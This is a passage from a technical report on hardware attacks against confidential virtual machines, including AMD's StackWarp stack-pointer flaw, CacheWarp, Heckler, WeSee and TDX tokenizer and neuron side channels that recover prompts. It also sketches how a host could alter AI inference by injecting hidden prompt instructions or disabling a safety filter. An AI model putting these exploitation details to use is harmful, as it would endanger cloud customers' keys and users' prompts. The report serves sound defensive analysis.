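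This broad search produced one hit, but it could have missed other flaws because it was not designed to show that the rest of the core is sound. The team left out bits already known to crash the machine and bits that software cannot change back. Whenever a flip crashed the guest or hung the host, they logged it, restarted and moved on. This was reasonable because they were looking for precise control over a guest, and a malicious host can always crash its own server, but some of those crashes could have masked a subtler flaw. The tests could also catch only wrong results, so they would have missed a setting that leaked the guest's data without changing any result.

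One of the bits that caused crashes can be set only once, and after that the host can no longer start an SEV-SNP guest. If a guest is already running when the host sets the bit, the guest times out on shutdown, the processor disables AMD's secure processor, and the host cannot resume the guest.

The team separately tested the control registers, another group of core settings. SEV-SNP stores a guest's control registers in the protected area with its other registers. While an SEV-SNP guest was running, the team tried to disable some of the processor's arithmetic instructions from the host, but the guest kept its own setting and continued normally.

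### Evidence that the stack engine is the cause

The explanation so far is a model that the researchers built from the outside, since AMD has not published the circuit's design. To test it, they used the processor's performance counters to see how many micro-operations different instructions needed with the bit in each position. If the bit controls the stack engine, switching the engine off should make stack instructions more expensive and leave unrelated instructions alone. These are the counts from the EPYC 9124's decoder:

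| Instruction | Engine on | Engine off |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 1 | 2 |
| Pop | 1 | 2 |
| Call followed by return | 5 | 11 |
| Add a constant to the stack pointer | 3 | 1 |
| Subtract a constant from the stack pointer | 3 | 1 |
| Subtract a constant from another register | 1 | 1 |

With the engine off, push and pop each need a second micro-operation to adjust the pointer, as they did on Intel's processors before the Pentium M. Arithmetic on the stack pointer needs fewer micro-operations, with an addition dropping from three to one, because there is no hidden offset to add in first. This drop is stronger evidence that the setting disables the engine, since a setting that merely made the front end less efficient could also have doubled the micro-operations for a push but would probably not have reduced those for an addition.

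The researchers also tested whether the processor was skipping instructions. They wrote a program that pushed eight zeros, moved the stack pointer back to its starting position, and then pushed eight non-zero values over them. If the processor had skipped a push, a zero would have remained. They found all eight non-zero values in memory every time, even after the program had crashed, which showed that the pushes had run and only the pointer was wrong.

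The counts changed for instructions that involve the stack pointer but stayed the same for ordinary arithmetic on other registers, and programs ran correctly when the other thread was idle, so the front end was not misreading instructions in general. The evidence also counted against a third explanation, that AMD's cores keep hidden offsets for several registers and the stack pointer was just the first to go wrong. The obvious candidate for another such register was the base pointer, which programs often use to mark the start of a function's local data, but its counts did not change. The team also saw crashes only in code that worked with the stack.

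*One Flew over the Stack Engine's Nest* (Niederer, Rüegge and colleagues, 2025), from ETH Zurich, presented side-channel attacks on the same circuit. According to Zhang and colleagues, the ETH group identified the same control bit and proposed using it to turn the stack engine off, which would prevent the leak. This is some independent support for the conclusion that the bit switches the engine. The ETH group also described instructions on Zen 5 that make it easier to prepare an offset of a particular size, which has made StackWarp slightly simpler to carry out.

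The two attacks need different defences. AMD's *Microarchitectural Attacks on the Stack Engine* (2025) responds to the ETH findings with the company's usual advice on writing code that does not leak secrets through its behaviour. That advice does not protect against StackWarp, because the attacker can change what a program does without learning anything from its behaviour, and even a cryptographic library that follows the advice perfectly still uses the stack.

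### How large and how reliable the shift is

On the EPYC 9124, the largest single shift the researchers measured was 640 bytes in either direction, equivalent to 80 pushes. That seems too large for a stack engine like the one Intel described for the Pentium M, whose offset is a signed 8-bit number and can't exceed 127. The researchers' explanation is that AMD's engine counts in units of 8 bytes, the size of one stack item, which would make the limit 127 × 8 = 1,016 bytes. They never reached that limit, probably because the core can have only so many stack instructions in flight at once.

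The 1,016-byte figure is an inference, and it doesn't matter much for security. An attacker who needs a larger shift can apply several smaller ones in a row. Most attacks need far less, because a small function may use only a few dozen bytes of stack. The team got past an SSH server's password check with a shift of 32 bytes.

Precision matters more than size, since the shift has to arrive between two particular instructions. To measure this, the team used single-stepping to stop the guest at a chosen point, injected a shift, and checked how many instructions the guest had completed. They did this 100 times on the EPYC 9124:

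| Result | Trials |
|---|---|
| Shift landed after exactly one guest instruction | 92 |
| Shift landed after several instructions, on the same page of code | 3 |
| Shift hit the host's own stack pointer, without ill effect | 4 |
| Host or guest crashed | 0 |

The researchers do not explain the one trial missing from these figures. The four misses came from the brief switch between host and guest. If the release comes slightly too early or too late, the core applies the offset to the host's pointer, and the host can restore the pointer and try again. A hundred trials without a crash suggest a true crash rate below about 3%, so repeated guest crashes are unlikely to alert an operator to the attack.

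The researchers ran the trials on a quiet machine they had prepared. A real server is busier, but here the attacker runs the server and can use the host's control over scheduling and clock speed to recreate most of the laboratory's conditions. The 92% success rate is only for shifting the stack pointer. Breaking into a guest also requires finding the right instruction to interrupt, and some of the team's attacks succeeded less often for that reason. A shift at the wrong instruction can also crash the program it hits, even if the guest survives.

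Better defences against single-stepping would make StackWarp harder but would not stop it. The host can instead use the page-fault channel to wait until the guest reaches a certain page of code. When the attack doesn't need to hit an exact instruction, rough timing and repeated attempts are enough.

### Which processors are affected

Zhang and colleagues confirmed the synchronisation flaw on eight AMD processors, covering every generation from the original Zen to Zen 5. Only two of the eight support SEV, and the flaw is useful to an attacker only on processors that do.

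| Generation | Processors with the flaw | SEV support |
|---|---|---|
| Zen | Ryzen 5 2500U | No |
| Zen+ | Ryzen 5 3550H | No |
| Zen 2 | EPYC 7252 | Yes |
| Zen 3 | Ryzen 7 5700G | No |
| Zen 3+ | Ryzen 9 6900HX | No |
| Zen 4 | Ryzen 7 PRO 7840U | No |
| Zen 4 | EPYC 9124 | Yes |
| Zen 5 | Ryzen 9 9950X | No |

SEV matters because only privileged software on the host can change the control bit. On an ordinary server, that software already has full access to the guest, so it would gain nothing by shifting a stack pointer.

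The evidence is less direct for some of the servers that people rent today. The EPYC 9124 is the only server processor on the list with SEV-SNP, which arrived with the third generation of EPYC. The EPYC 7252 belongs to the second generation and has only the older versions of SEV. The researchers write that they attacked SEV-SNP on fully patched Zen 5 hardware, but the only Zen 5 chip they list is a desktop model marked as lacking SEV support. Their results for Zen 3 and Zen 5 servers therefore seem to be inferred from consumer chips of the same generations. The inference is strong, since the same bit had the same effect on all eight processors. Customers should assume that an unpatched EPYC server from any of these generations is vulnerable.

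Zhang and colleagues point out that the attack also requires SMT, because the host has to change the bit from one thread while the other runs the stack instructions or the guest. Switching SMT off removes the second thread, which blocks the attack on a server that has not received AMD's patch. Leaving the neighbouring thread idle does not protect the guest, because the host can start its own code there at any time.

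Intel's processors have stack engines too, so the team repeated the search on a server with a Xeon Gold 6526Y and a guest protected by TDX. Some settings crashed the system, mostly for obvious reasons, such as disabling an instruction that every operating system needs. No change on one thread altered the guest's results on the other. This suggests that AMD's mistake was in how it synchronised the switch between threads, and that a stack engine is not dangerous in itself. The evidence in TDX's favour is modest, because the team tested only one Intel model and again set crashes aside. The result also does not show whether a TDX guest can be attacked in other ways.

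## What an attacker gains by moving the stack pointer

Shifting the stack pointer lets the host make the guest's own programs go wrong in ways the host can choose, but it doesn't let the host read the guest's memory. Zhang and colleagues used this to build four attacks: recovering a signing key, logging in without a password, gaining administrator rights, and running chosen code in the guest's kernel, the core of its operating system.

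### Returning to an earlier caller

Suppose a login program calls a function that checks the password, and that function calls another one to compare two pieces of text. Each call leaves a return address on the stack:

| Address | Contents |
|---|---|
| 992 | Where to continue in the login program |
| 984 | Where to continue in the password check |

When the comparison finishes, the stack pointer is at 984, so the processor should continue in the password check. If the host moves the pointer up by 8 bytes just before that, the processor reads the address at 992 instead and goes back to the login program without running the rest of the password check.

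Moving the stack pointer doesn't change the comparison's result, which is held in a register. C's standard comparison function returns 0 if two texts match and another number if they differ. The login program treats 0 as "refuse" and any other number as "accept", so the password check normally converts the result first. Without that conversion, the login program accepts a wrong password and refuses the right one. The researchers tried the attack 50 times on a small test program and got past the check 44 times.

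The guest itself put all the return addresses in this example on the stack. If attackers can also get their own data onto the stack, they can move the pointer to that data, and the next return instruction will jump to an address they picked. An attacker ordinarily needs a bug for this, such as a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than fits in the space reserved for it, but StackWarp can work even if the program has no bugs.

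### Reading or writing the wrong slot

The host can also shift the pointer, let the guest run an instruction or two, and shift it back by the same amount. The return addresses then line up again and the program keeps running, but it has already read or written the wrong place on the stack.

After a small shift, the program uses a neighbouring stack slot. Zhang and colleagues describe how an attacker could use this to get around stack canaries, the check values that compilers put between a function's variables and its return address. An overflow would normally have to overwrite the canary to reach the return address, and the program stops if the canary has changed. But if the host shifts the stack pointer while the program reads its input, the input can overwrite the return address and the canary check still passes.

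After a larger shift, a write can land in an unused part of the stack, where it has no effect. The team's test program stored the location of the correct password in a local variable and accepted any login if that variable was empty. The team made the write miss the variable, leaving it empty, and the program accepted the login in 45 of 50 attempts. The failed attempts in both tests crashed the program, but the guest kept running.

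### Recovering an RSA key

Servers sign messages with RSA to prove who they are. The server signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The public key includes a number N, the product of two secret primes, p and q. Anyone who finds p or q can work out the private key.

To sign a message x, the server computes x^d mod N, where d is the private exponent and "mod N" means the remainder after dividing by N. This is slow for large numbers, so many libraries do the calculation once mod p and once mod q, then combine the results. With this shortcut, an error in only one of the two calculations lets an attacker recover the key.

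Take p = 11 and q = 13, so N = 143, with a public exponent e = 7 and a private exponent d = 103. The server signs the message 9 twice, and the attacker disturbs the first half of the second run:

| | Correct run | Faulty run |
|---|---|---|
| Half computed mod 11 | 3 | 5 |
| Half computed mod 13 | 9 | 9 |
| Combined signature | 113 | 126 |

Both signatures leave a remainder of 9 when divided by 13, so the difference between them must be a multiple of 13. It isn't a multiple of 11, because those remainders differ. The attacker subtracts one signature from the other and looks for the greatest common divisor (gcd) of the result and N:

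gcd(126 − 113, 143) = gcd(13, 143) = 13

The factor q is 13, and p is 143 / 13 = 11. The private exponent is the number that, multiplied by 7, leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (11 − 1) × (13 − 1) = 120. It is 103, since 7 × 103 = 721 = 6 × 120 + 1. The key in Zhang and colleagues' attack had an N of 2,048 bits, or about 617 digits. Trying factors is impractical for a number that large, but finding a greatest common divisor is still easy.

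The researchers attacked a guest that signed messages with Intel's IPP cryptography library. They collected one correct signature, then shifted the stack pointer while the guest signed the same message again. They chose a point in the calculation at random and targeted it in 100 attempts, of which 49 produced a usable faulty signature. The other 51 either crashed the signing program or had no effect. Every usable signature revealed the whole private key, and each attempt took less than 0.1 seconds on average.

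The attacker must control the host and find a service that signs the same message twice, but doesn't need to choose or know the message. Signature schemes that mix fresh random data into every message don't meet this condition. The library also has to release the faulty signature. A library that first checks the signature with the public key would catch the error, since 113^7 mod 143 gives back the message 9 and 126^7 mod 143 does not.

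### From outside the guest to root

OpenSSH is a widely used program that lets administrators log into Linux servers remotely. Its password check calls a function that fetches the account's stored password hash. The researchers shifted the stack pointer just before this function returned, so that it skipped the rest of the check and returned directly to the code that had called the check. The function's result was the hash's memory address, which is non-zero, and OpenSSH treats any non-zero result at that point as a correct password.

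The attack on OpenSSH's password check worked in 7 of 10 attempts on an EPYC 9124, each within 8 seconds. The researchers used the processor's performance counters to recognise the target instruction. In the three failures, the counts did not match the expected pattern, so they did not shift the stack pointer and OpenSSH rejected the password as usual. The attack assumes that the guest runs an SSH server that accepts passwords. On a Zen 5 server that hides the guest's performance counters, the attacker would also have to locate the instruction another way.

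The third attack starts from an ordinary user account in the guest, such as one the attacker has logged into over SSH. On Linux, the administrator account is called root and has the user ID 0. A program called sudo runs commands as root for users who have permission. It first gets the user's ID from the kernel, and if the ID is 0, it continues without prompting for a password.

The kernel returns to the program by reloading the program's registers from neighbouring slots on the stack. The researchers shifted the pointer by one slot just before the kernel loaded the user number, and shifted it back one instruction later. The kernel therefore loaded the value from the previous slot a second time, which for sudo was 0. The account they used had no permission to run anything as root, but they became root in 16 of 20 attempts, again within 8 seconds each and without crashing the guest.

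Updating OpenSSH or sudo would not prevent these attacks, because both programs are correct and the processor runs them wrongly.

### Running code in the kernel

The fourth attack also starts from an ordinary account, and the attacker has to know where the kernel is in memory. Linux randomises this location at every start, but the attack relied on earlier work showing that attackers can find it. A program in the guest made a routine request that copies up to 120 bytes of the program's data onto the kernel's stack. Just before the kernel returned from the request, the host moved the stack pointer to that data. The data consisted of addresses of code already in the kernel, and the kernel ran that code in the order the attacker had chosen.

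This succeeded in all 10 attempts, but the evidence is weaker than it appears because the team used a Ryzen 7 PRO 7840U, a laptop processor that their own list marks as lacking SEV support, so the result can't come from an SEV-SNP guest. The attack would probably also work on the EPYC 9124, though perhaps not every time, since that chip has the same generation of cores and the SSH and sudo attacks worked on it. The researchers only made the kernel halt, which a malicious host can do to a guest anyway, but the test matters because the attacker chose which kernel code ran. Stealing data this way would take more work, as 120 bytes have room for only 15 addresses.

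### Why failed attempts cost the attacker little

If each attempt succeeds with probability r, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − r)^n

For the SSH attack, r is 0.7, so the probability that at least one of three attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.3³ = 97.3%. The next table shows how many attempts an attacker would need for a 99% chance of success.

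| Attack | Success per attempt | Attempts for 99% | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSA key | 49% | 7 | Under 1 second |
| SSH login | 70% | 4 | Up to 32 seconds |
| Root through sudo | 80% | 3 | Up to 24 seconds |

The success rates for SSH and sudo come from few attempts. A true rate between about 35% and 93% could plausibly produce 7 successes out of 10. But even at 35%, at least one of ten attempts would succeed almost 99% of the time.

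Retrying works only if a failure leaves the target running and nobody reacts to it. None of the failed attempts crashed the guest. A failed SSH attempt looks like a mistyped password, which is common on servers open to the internet, although a guest that locks an account after two or three wrong passwords would make the attack harder. A failed attempt on the RSA key can crash the signing program, and the attacker then has to wait for it to restart. Customers might notice repeated crashes if they collect their guests' crash reports themselves instead of relying on the server's operator, who may be the attacker.

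### CacheWarp, Heckler and WeSee

The fixes for earlier attacks on SEV-SNP's integrity did not stop StackWarp, because each closed a different route into the guest.

A core keeps recently written data in its cache and copies it to memory later. In *CacheWarp*, Zhang, Gerlach and colleagues used a processor instruction that empties the cache without copying the data first. A malicious host could pause the guest after a write and run this instruction, and the guest would resume with the older value from memory. The reverse map table didn't stop this, because the host never wrote to the guest's pages or changed their owner. If the lost write was a return address, the function returned its result to the site of an earlier call, much like the first effect of StackWarp.

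CacheWarp also recovered an RSA key from an SEV-SNP guest, where 100 attempts produced 28 usable signatures and one system crash. Its attack on OpenSSH succeeded in all 10 runs and its attack on sudo in 99 of 100, but both ran on an EPYC 7252, which lacks SEV-SNP. The researchers expected both attacks to work on SEV-SNP with some engineering work.

In November 2023 AMD released a microcode patch and new firmware for third-generation EPYC processors, and said the fourth generation was not affected. It offered no fix for the first two generations, saying that SEV and SEV-ES were not designed to protect integrity. Customers could hardly have fixed this themselves. The researchers tried a workaround in which every program checks that its writes have reached memory, but it slowed their unoptimised test programs by a factor of about 194.

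StackWarp doesn't involve the cache, so it still worked on processors that were patched against CacheWarp or had never been vulnerable to it. Both flaws arose because the host could change a setting of the core that should have been locked while a protected guest was running. According to Zhang and colleagues, AMD's patch for CacheWarp blocked changes to one such setting, but not to the one that turns the stack engine on and off.

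In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) misled the guest's operating system without causing any error in the processor. Linux has an old method for programs to request a service from the kernel, which is to raise interrupt 128. Shutemov explains in *x86/coco*, the note to a Linux patch, that the kernel treated an interrupt with this number from outside the guest as if a program had raised it. A host could therefore send one just after a password check had failed, and the kernel would handle it as a request and write the result over the "0" that meant failure. The team got past OpenSSH and sudo this way on both SEV-SNP and TDX.

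On SEV-SNP, the host could also inject false errors, such as a division by zero, which Linux passes on to the running program. Ahoi Attacks' *Breaking Confidential VMs with Malicious Interrupts* (2024), the Heckler team's website, gives the example of a program that keeps a running average and discards a data point on an error. By timing the errors, the host can choose which data points count. The team used such errors to change the results of statistical and text analysis programs. TDX blocks these injected errors in hardware.

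Phoronix's *Linux Dealing With x86 32-bit Software Security Issue For Intel TDX* reports that Linux 6.7 disabled the old request method by default in TDX and SEV guests, and that developers planned to add the change to supported versions back to 6.0. They soon restored the method on TDX, with a check on where the interrupt came from. In April 2024, the Heckler team still knew of no fix for the false errors on AMD except a restricted interrupt mode that standard Linux did not yet support. Microsoft told the team that its Azure cloud already used such modes.

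*WeSee* (2024), from largely the same group, describes an attack on the channel through which an SEV-SNP guest asks the hypervisor for help. When the guest needs something, the processor raises a special exception, and the guest's kernel copies certain values to or from a shared page. A malicious host could fake this exception, and the kernel did not check whether the guest had asked for anything. Each fake exception made the kernel give the host a value or accept one from it. By combining many fake exceptions, the researchers could read and write the guest's memory. They extracted the keys protecting an NGINX web server's connections, switched off firewall rules and opened a command line as root. They needed only the page-fault channel, not single-stepping.

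Zhang and colleagues list the interrupt attacks as mitigated. Customers could protect themselves against the main Heckler attack by updating Linux inside their own guests. The fixes for CacheWarp and StackWarp are in the processor's microcode, so customers depend on the host's operator to install them.

### What this could mean for an inference server

Zhang and colleagues did not attack an AI service, so the following is inferred from what root can access on a Linux server and how a prompt travels through a confidential virtual machine.

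An attacker with root access to the guest that runs the model could read the inference program's memory, including the current prompts and answers of every user the guest is serving. The attacker could also copy the session keys that protect the connections to users' phones and to the GPU. Because the host carries this traffic, it could then use the keys to decrypt it from outside the guest. The nearest precedent is the WeSee attack, which extracted keys from a web server.

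The weights would be at risk too, because the guest holds the key to them, decrypts them, and loads them onto the GPU. Their size protects them against a slow side channel but would offer little protection here. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up a terabyte, which a 10-gigabit-per-second network connection can carry in about 13 minutes.

Root access would also let the attacker change the model's answers, for example by replacing the weights, adding hidden instructions to prompts or switching off a safety filter. The model's main calculations run on the GPU, where StackWarp has no effect, but the guest prepares the input and handles the output. Heckler's altered statistics show that a host can change results without the customer seeing an error. If a developer uses an enclave to prove which model it ran, a shifted pointer might make the recording software hash one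 set of weights and load another. The attacker could also request a new attestation report containing their own public key. The report would still show the fingerprint of the original software, so a customer might trust it and encrypt prompts with the attacker's key.

Getting that far would probably be harder than in the laboratory. A carefully built inference guest may have no SSH server, no sudo and no ordinary user accounts, which would rule out the SSH and sudo attacks as Zhang and colleagues carried them out. But its software still makes yes-or-no decisions that an attacker might be able to change. The loader in Anthropic's proposed design accepts only signed programs, for example, and a server with many users has to check who may see which conversation.

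The attacker would first have to find the right instruction, which is easier with a copy of the guest's software. Operators who wrote the software have one, and so does everyone else if the service publishes its programs for users to verify. But retries could be slower than in the RSA test. If a misplaced shift crashes the inference program, the server has to reload the weights before the next attempt, and users will notice the interruption.

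### Why AMD rates the flaw so low

AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* rates the flaw 3.2 out of 10 ("low") under version 3.1 of CVSS, the industry's standard severity scale, and 4.6 ("medium") under version 4.0. Zhang and colleagues see it as a way to take over a protected virtual machine completely. In a statement in SecurityWeek's *New 'StackWarp' Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors*, they say customers can no longer rely on the isolation between a guest and its host.

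Part of the gap arises because CVSS counts the need for administrator privileges as a barrier, even for a technology meant to resist the administrator. But the bigger reason is how AMD judged the damage. It entered a low impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The published CVSS 3.1 formula shows how much each judgement matters:

| Assumptions | Score |
|---|---|
| AMD's own | 3.2 (low) |
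| The same, but the attacker needs no special privileges | 4.3 (medium) |
| AMD's privileges, but high impact on integrity and confidentiality | 7.9 (high) |

Removing the privilege requirement adds only about one point to the severity score, while rating the impact as high adds almost five. AMD may have counted only the corrupted pointer and not what an attacker can do with it. That would be a narrow reading, since the researchers recovered a private key and gained root access, and both results are hard to reconcile with "no impact on confidentiality". AMD also gave CacheWarp a 5.3, although that attack needs the same control of the host and leads to much the same results.

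Other databases don't settle the matter. NIST's *CVE-2025-29943 Detail* (2026) shows AMD's score but no assessment by NIST, the US standards agency. Tenable's *CVE-2025-29943* (2026) lists a version 3.0 score of 7.8, which is closer to the researchers' view but is wrongly based on the assumption that an attacker with few privileges could exploit the flaw.

Attacks in practice may well be rare. Tenable's page also lists an EPSS score of 0.013%, the estimated probability that someone will exploit the flaw within the next 30 days. SecurityWeek likewise considers the chance small, because the attacker would have to be a rogue employee of the cloud provider or a skilled intruder in its systems. That should reassure an average company more than a customer who bought a confidential virtual machine out of distrust of the provider. Many organisations patch flaws in order of CVSS score, which would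 put StackWarp far down the list. Operators of SEV-SNP servers should instead treat it as a high-severity flaw.

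## Checking whether the host can recover prompts from memory accesses

StackWarp depends on a flaw that AMD has patched. On a fully patched machine, a host can still recover prompts by watching which parts of memory the guest uses, without changing anything the guest computes. Two research teams did this to Intel TDX guests in 2026, one by watching the program that prepares the prompt for the model and the other by watching the model itself.

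### Why encryption does not hide addresses

Memory encryption encrypts the data stored at an address but not the address, because the hardware needs it to find the data. Through the page-fault channel, the host can learn that the guest has just used a particular page. The host may already know what that page holds, because much of the software and data in a guest is public.

*Closing the Intel TDX Page Fault Side Channel*, a post on the forum of the blockchain research group Flashbots, gives an example. A program uses pages 1 to 4 if a secret bit is 1 and pages 5 to 8 if it is 0. The attacker first runs the program with each value and records which pages it touches. When the victim later runs the program, the attacker compares the new page faults with the two recordings to learn the bit.

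On TDX, the host has to call the TDX module to block a page. The module allows this because hypervisors sometimes need to reclaim memory or move a guest to another server. According to the Flashbots post, this puts TDX in roughly the same position as SGX in 2015, when researchers first demonstrated the page-fault channel. The main difference is that an attacker on TDX must also work out which physical page holds which part of the program.

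Most of a language model's computation reveals little about the prompt through memory accesses, because a standard model multiplies by the same weights in the same order whatever the user typed. However, the tokenizer, which processes the text before the model does, accesses memory in a pattern that depends heavily on the text.

### How a tokenizer gives words away

A tokenizer splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. Meta's Llama 3.2 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and Google's Gemma 3 has 262,144. The tokenizer usually looks up a token's number in a hash map, a table that uses a formula to assign every token to one of many short lists, called buckets. It calculates the bucket for a piece of text, then searches that list until it finds a match.

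Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *TDXRay*, illustrate this with the text "Hello World":

| Text to look up | Bucket | Entries the tokenizer reads, in order |
|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | 2,813 | "PAINT", "Hello" |
| " World" | 3,642 | " Gener", "thereum", " World" |

The tokenizer stops at the match, so the last entry it reads in each bucket is the word in the prompt. Because the vocabulary and the formula are public, a host that can tell which entries the tokenizer reads can reconstruct the text even though memory stays encrypted.

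Many tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which builds longer tokens from single characters and gives an observer further clues. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "BPE" with a space in front. The tokenizer first looks up the pairs space + B, B + P and P + E in a table of merging rules. If its next lookups treat "space B" as a single piece, the observer knows that it merged the first pair. The rules always give the same result for the same text, so an observer can replay the whole process from the memory addresses.

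An attacker needs the tokenizer's vocabulary, but not the model's weights, to recover prompts from memory accesses. Companies that adapt a public model for confidential use normally keep its public vocabulary, so hiding the adapted weights does not protect the prompts. A confidential GPU doesn't protect them either, because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU.

### What TDXRay observes

Tracking page accesses alone is too coarse to identify words. In the program that Hornetz and colleagues attacked, the entries for Llama 3.2's vocabulary filled 2,175 pages, with about 59 tokens per page. Their tracing tool, TDXRay, narrows each access down to a single 64-byte cache line, and each page contains 64 of these lines.

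The host first blocks the pages that hold the table. When the tokenizer touches one, the host learns which page it was from the page fault. The host lets the access go ahead and waits until the guest touches another blocked page. It then checks which lines of the first page are in the processor's cache, since those are the ones the tokenizer has just used.

A host that tries to read a TDX guest's private memory gets only zeros. But Intel's caches can't hold the same line under two encryption keys at once, so if the guest has recently used a line, the host's attempt to read it forces the guest's copy out of the cache, which takes extra time. The delay also shows whether the guest read the line or wrote to it.

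The researchers also found a method that needs no clock. Some Intel processors let a program group several memory operations into a transaction, which the processor cancels if something interferes. When a host tries to read a guest's line inside a transaction, the processor cancels the transaction if the line is in the nearest cache and completes it otherwise, so the host can tell whether the line was there.

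The team compared the methods on an old version of the AES cipher that is known to leak and is often used as a benchmark. The transaction method gave the right answer in all 1,000 runs, using 100 encryptions for each input value tested. The timing method needed 2,000 encryptions per value and was right in 99.4% of runs. A right answer revealed only part of one byte of the key, so the test shows how accurately the host can observe the guest but falls well short of stealing a key.

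The attack affected all three generations of Intel server processor that the team tested. The attacker has to control the host's software. Hornetz and colleagues (2026) explain on their project's website that the attacker needs no physical access to the server.

### How well TDXRay recovered prompts

An attacker first has to find the tokenizer's table in the guest's memory. The researchers did this by sending the service their own prompts and watching which pages it accessed for which words. This took about six hours for Llama 3.2 and was almost perfectly accurate. They used around 4,000 prompts but describe a way to do it with about 120. The resulting map stays valid until the program restarts.

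The operator of a public AI service can easily send it prompts, by signing up as a user if necessary. This is harder if a customer rents a confidential virtual machine and accepts prompts only from its own staff.

Once the attacker has the map, a single observation of each prompt is enough to recover it. The recording includes many extra fragments, because the tokenizer looks up candidate pieces before it arrives at the final tokens. For a prompt that began with "Please", it looked up pieces such as "le", "ea" and "lease". It also looks up the final tokens in order, so one stretch of the recording contains the prompt as the user wrote it. The team used a language model, GPT-5 nano, to pick out that stretch.

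They measured success by comparing the recovered text with the original:

similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits needed) / (length of the longer text)

A 50-character prompt recovered with four wrong characters would score 92%. The first three rows below come from 500 one-sentence questions. The next two come from 500 invented customer profiles, where a secret counted as recovered only if it appeared without error in the raw result.

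| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Questions recovered perfectly | 287 of 500 | 316 of 500 |
| Questions with similarity below 50% | 26 | 14 |
| US Social Security numbers recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Complete card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |

Many of the errors in the recovered text would matter little to an attacker. For example, in street addresses recovered from Llama 3.2, the full stop in "Ave." often came out as a slash. Users would notice little delay, since tokenizing a question under observation took an average of 62 milliseconds with Llama 3.2 and 346 with Gemma 3.

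These figures come from conditions that favoured the attacker. The guest had one virtual processor and ran a purpose-built program based on llama.cpp, a popular open-source program for running language models. It handled one prompt at a time, and the attacker already knew where the table was. A commercial server tokenizes prompts from many users at once, which should make the recordings harder to separate by prompt. But the host controls when each virtual processor runs, so it may still be able to separate them. A provider that relies on a busy server to hide prompts should have someone test whether the host can do this.

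The program converts the model's answer from numbers back to text, again looking up each token in a table. Hornetz and colleagues expect this step to leak in much the same way but did not attack it. In *Detokenization Leaks* (2026), Weiss, Mirsky and colleagues recovered answers from models on a local computer by watching the cache during this step. They did not attack a confidential virtual machine, and part of their method needs memory that attacker and victim share. TDXRay does not need shared memory, so a host could plausibly combine the two methods.

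### SparSEEty and software that skips neurons

Tokenizers are a small part of an AI service, and a provider could replace a leaky one. *SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows that the model can also leak the prompt if the software running it uses certain shortcuts.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of neurons. A neuron calculates a number from the current token and its context, and the layer multiplies that number by the neuron's weights. In some models, most of these numbers are zero for any given token, so the weights they multiply don't affect the result. PowerInfer, a program for running models efficiently, saves time by not reading those weights, so which weights it reads depends on the text.

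In the models the team tested, each neuron's weights take up 6 or 8 KB, which is more than a page. An attacker can therefore tell which neurons are active from page faults alone, without watching the cache.

The host also provides the guest's virtual disk, so it can watch the guest load the model and track where the weights go in memory. It then watches up to 100 neurons in the first layer, which has between 11,008 and 24,576 depending on the model, and records which ones are active for each token. Fifteen neurons, each on or off, can form 2^15 = 32,768 patterns, which in principle is enough to tell apart the 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary, but in practice some tokens produce the same pattern, so the attacker needs to watch more.

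The attacker turns the patterns into text using a copy of the model, which ranks the possible next tokens at each position by how likely they are to follow the text recovered so far. The attacker then picks the most likely token that would produce the observed pattern. Mistakes can look convincing. With 40 neurons, the text recovered from a prompt containing the date "19 April 1984" had the year 2001 instead.

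#### What a BLEU score above 0.95 means

Jo and colleagues measured accuracy with BLEU, a score that researchers developed to compare machine translations with human ones. It counts how many short runs of tokens in the recovered text also appear in the original:

BLEU = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

Here p₁ is the share of single tokens that match, p₂ the share of two-token runs, and so on up to four-token runs. The factor b lowers the score if the recovered text is shorter than the original and is 1 otherwise, so a perfect copy scores 1.

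Suppose the original is "My appointment is on the ninth of May" and the attacker recovers it with "June" in place of "May". If each word is one token, 7 of 8 tokens match, as do 6 of 7 pairs, 5 of 6 runs of three and 4 of 5 runs of four. These shares multiply to 0.5, and the score is the fourth root of that, 0.84. In a 40-word text, the same mistake at the end would give 0.97. A score above 0.95 therefore means the attacker has nearly all the text, though one name or date may still be wrong.

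With 100 neurons, the attack scored above 0.95 on all five models and all five collections of text, which included medical questions, court cases and airline reviews. It recovered the model's responses as well as the prompts. Watching 15 to 100 neurons slowed the model by 3.7% to 7.2%, which a user would hardly notice. Watching every neuron in the first layer slowed it by 33% to 114%.

#### When the attack applies

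SparSEEty doesn't require the attacker to send any prompts, but it makes three other assumptions:

- The model runs at least partly on the ordinary processor.
- The attacker has the weights of the base model, for example because they are public.
- The software skips inactive neurons.

The researchers tested how far the first two assumptions could be relaxed. They adapted each model with a small set of extra weights that the attacker did not have. Using 200 neurons, the attack still scored at least 0.98 on four of the five models, and using 400 it reached 0.91 on the fifth, OPT-6.7b. The adaptation was light, just two rounds of training on news headlines, so the result may not apply to a model that a company has changed more heavily.

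Running the whole model on a GPU defeats the attack. Some services keep only the most active neurons on the GPU and run the rest on the CPU, so the team tested the attack with half the neurons on each. Monitoring 50 neurons was still enough to recover the text completely from three models. The attack's score reached 0.90 on Nemotron with 400 monitored neurons but stayed close to zero on OPT-6.7b.

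TDXRay is the more serious threat to a service that runs an ordinary model entirely on GPUs, since the tokenizer will usually still be on the CPU. Two of the five models in the SparSEEty tests, Llama 2 and Gemma, don't naturally have many inactive neurons, so the team had to modify PowerInfer to ignore the weaker half of each model's neurons before the attack could work.

Other shortcuts depend on the text. Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only a few parts of the network. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses the next few tokens and the main model checks them, so predictable text comes out faster. Many services keep the results of earlier processing, which speeds up prompts that begin the same way. Jo and colleagues cite attacks on all three. Several of these attacks work through response times or through other users' requests in the same batch, so using a GPU would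 not by itself stop them.

### What single-stepping still achieves on TDX

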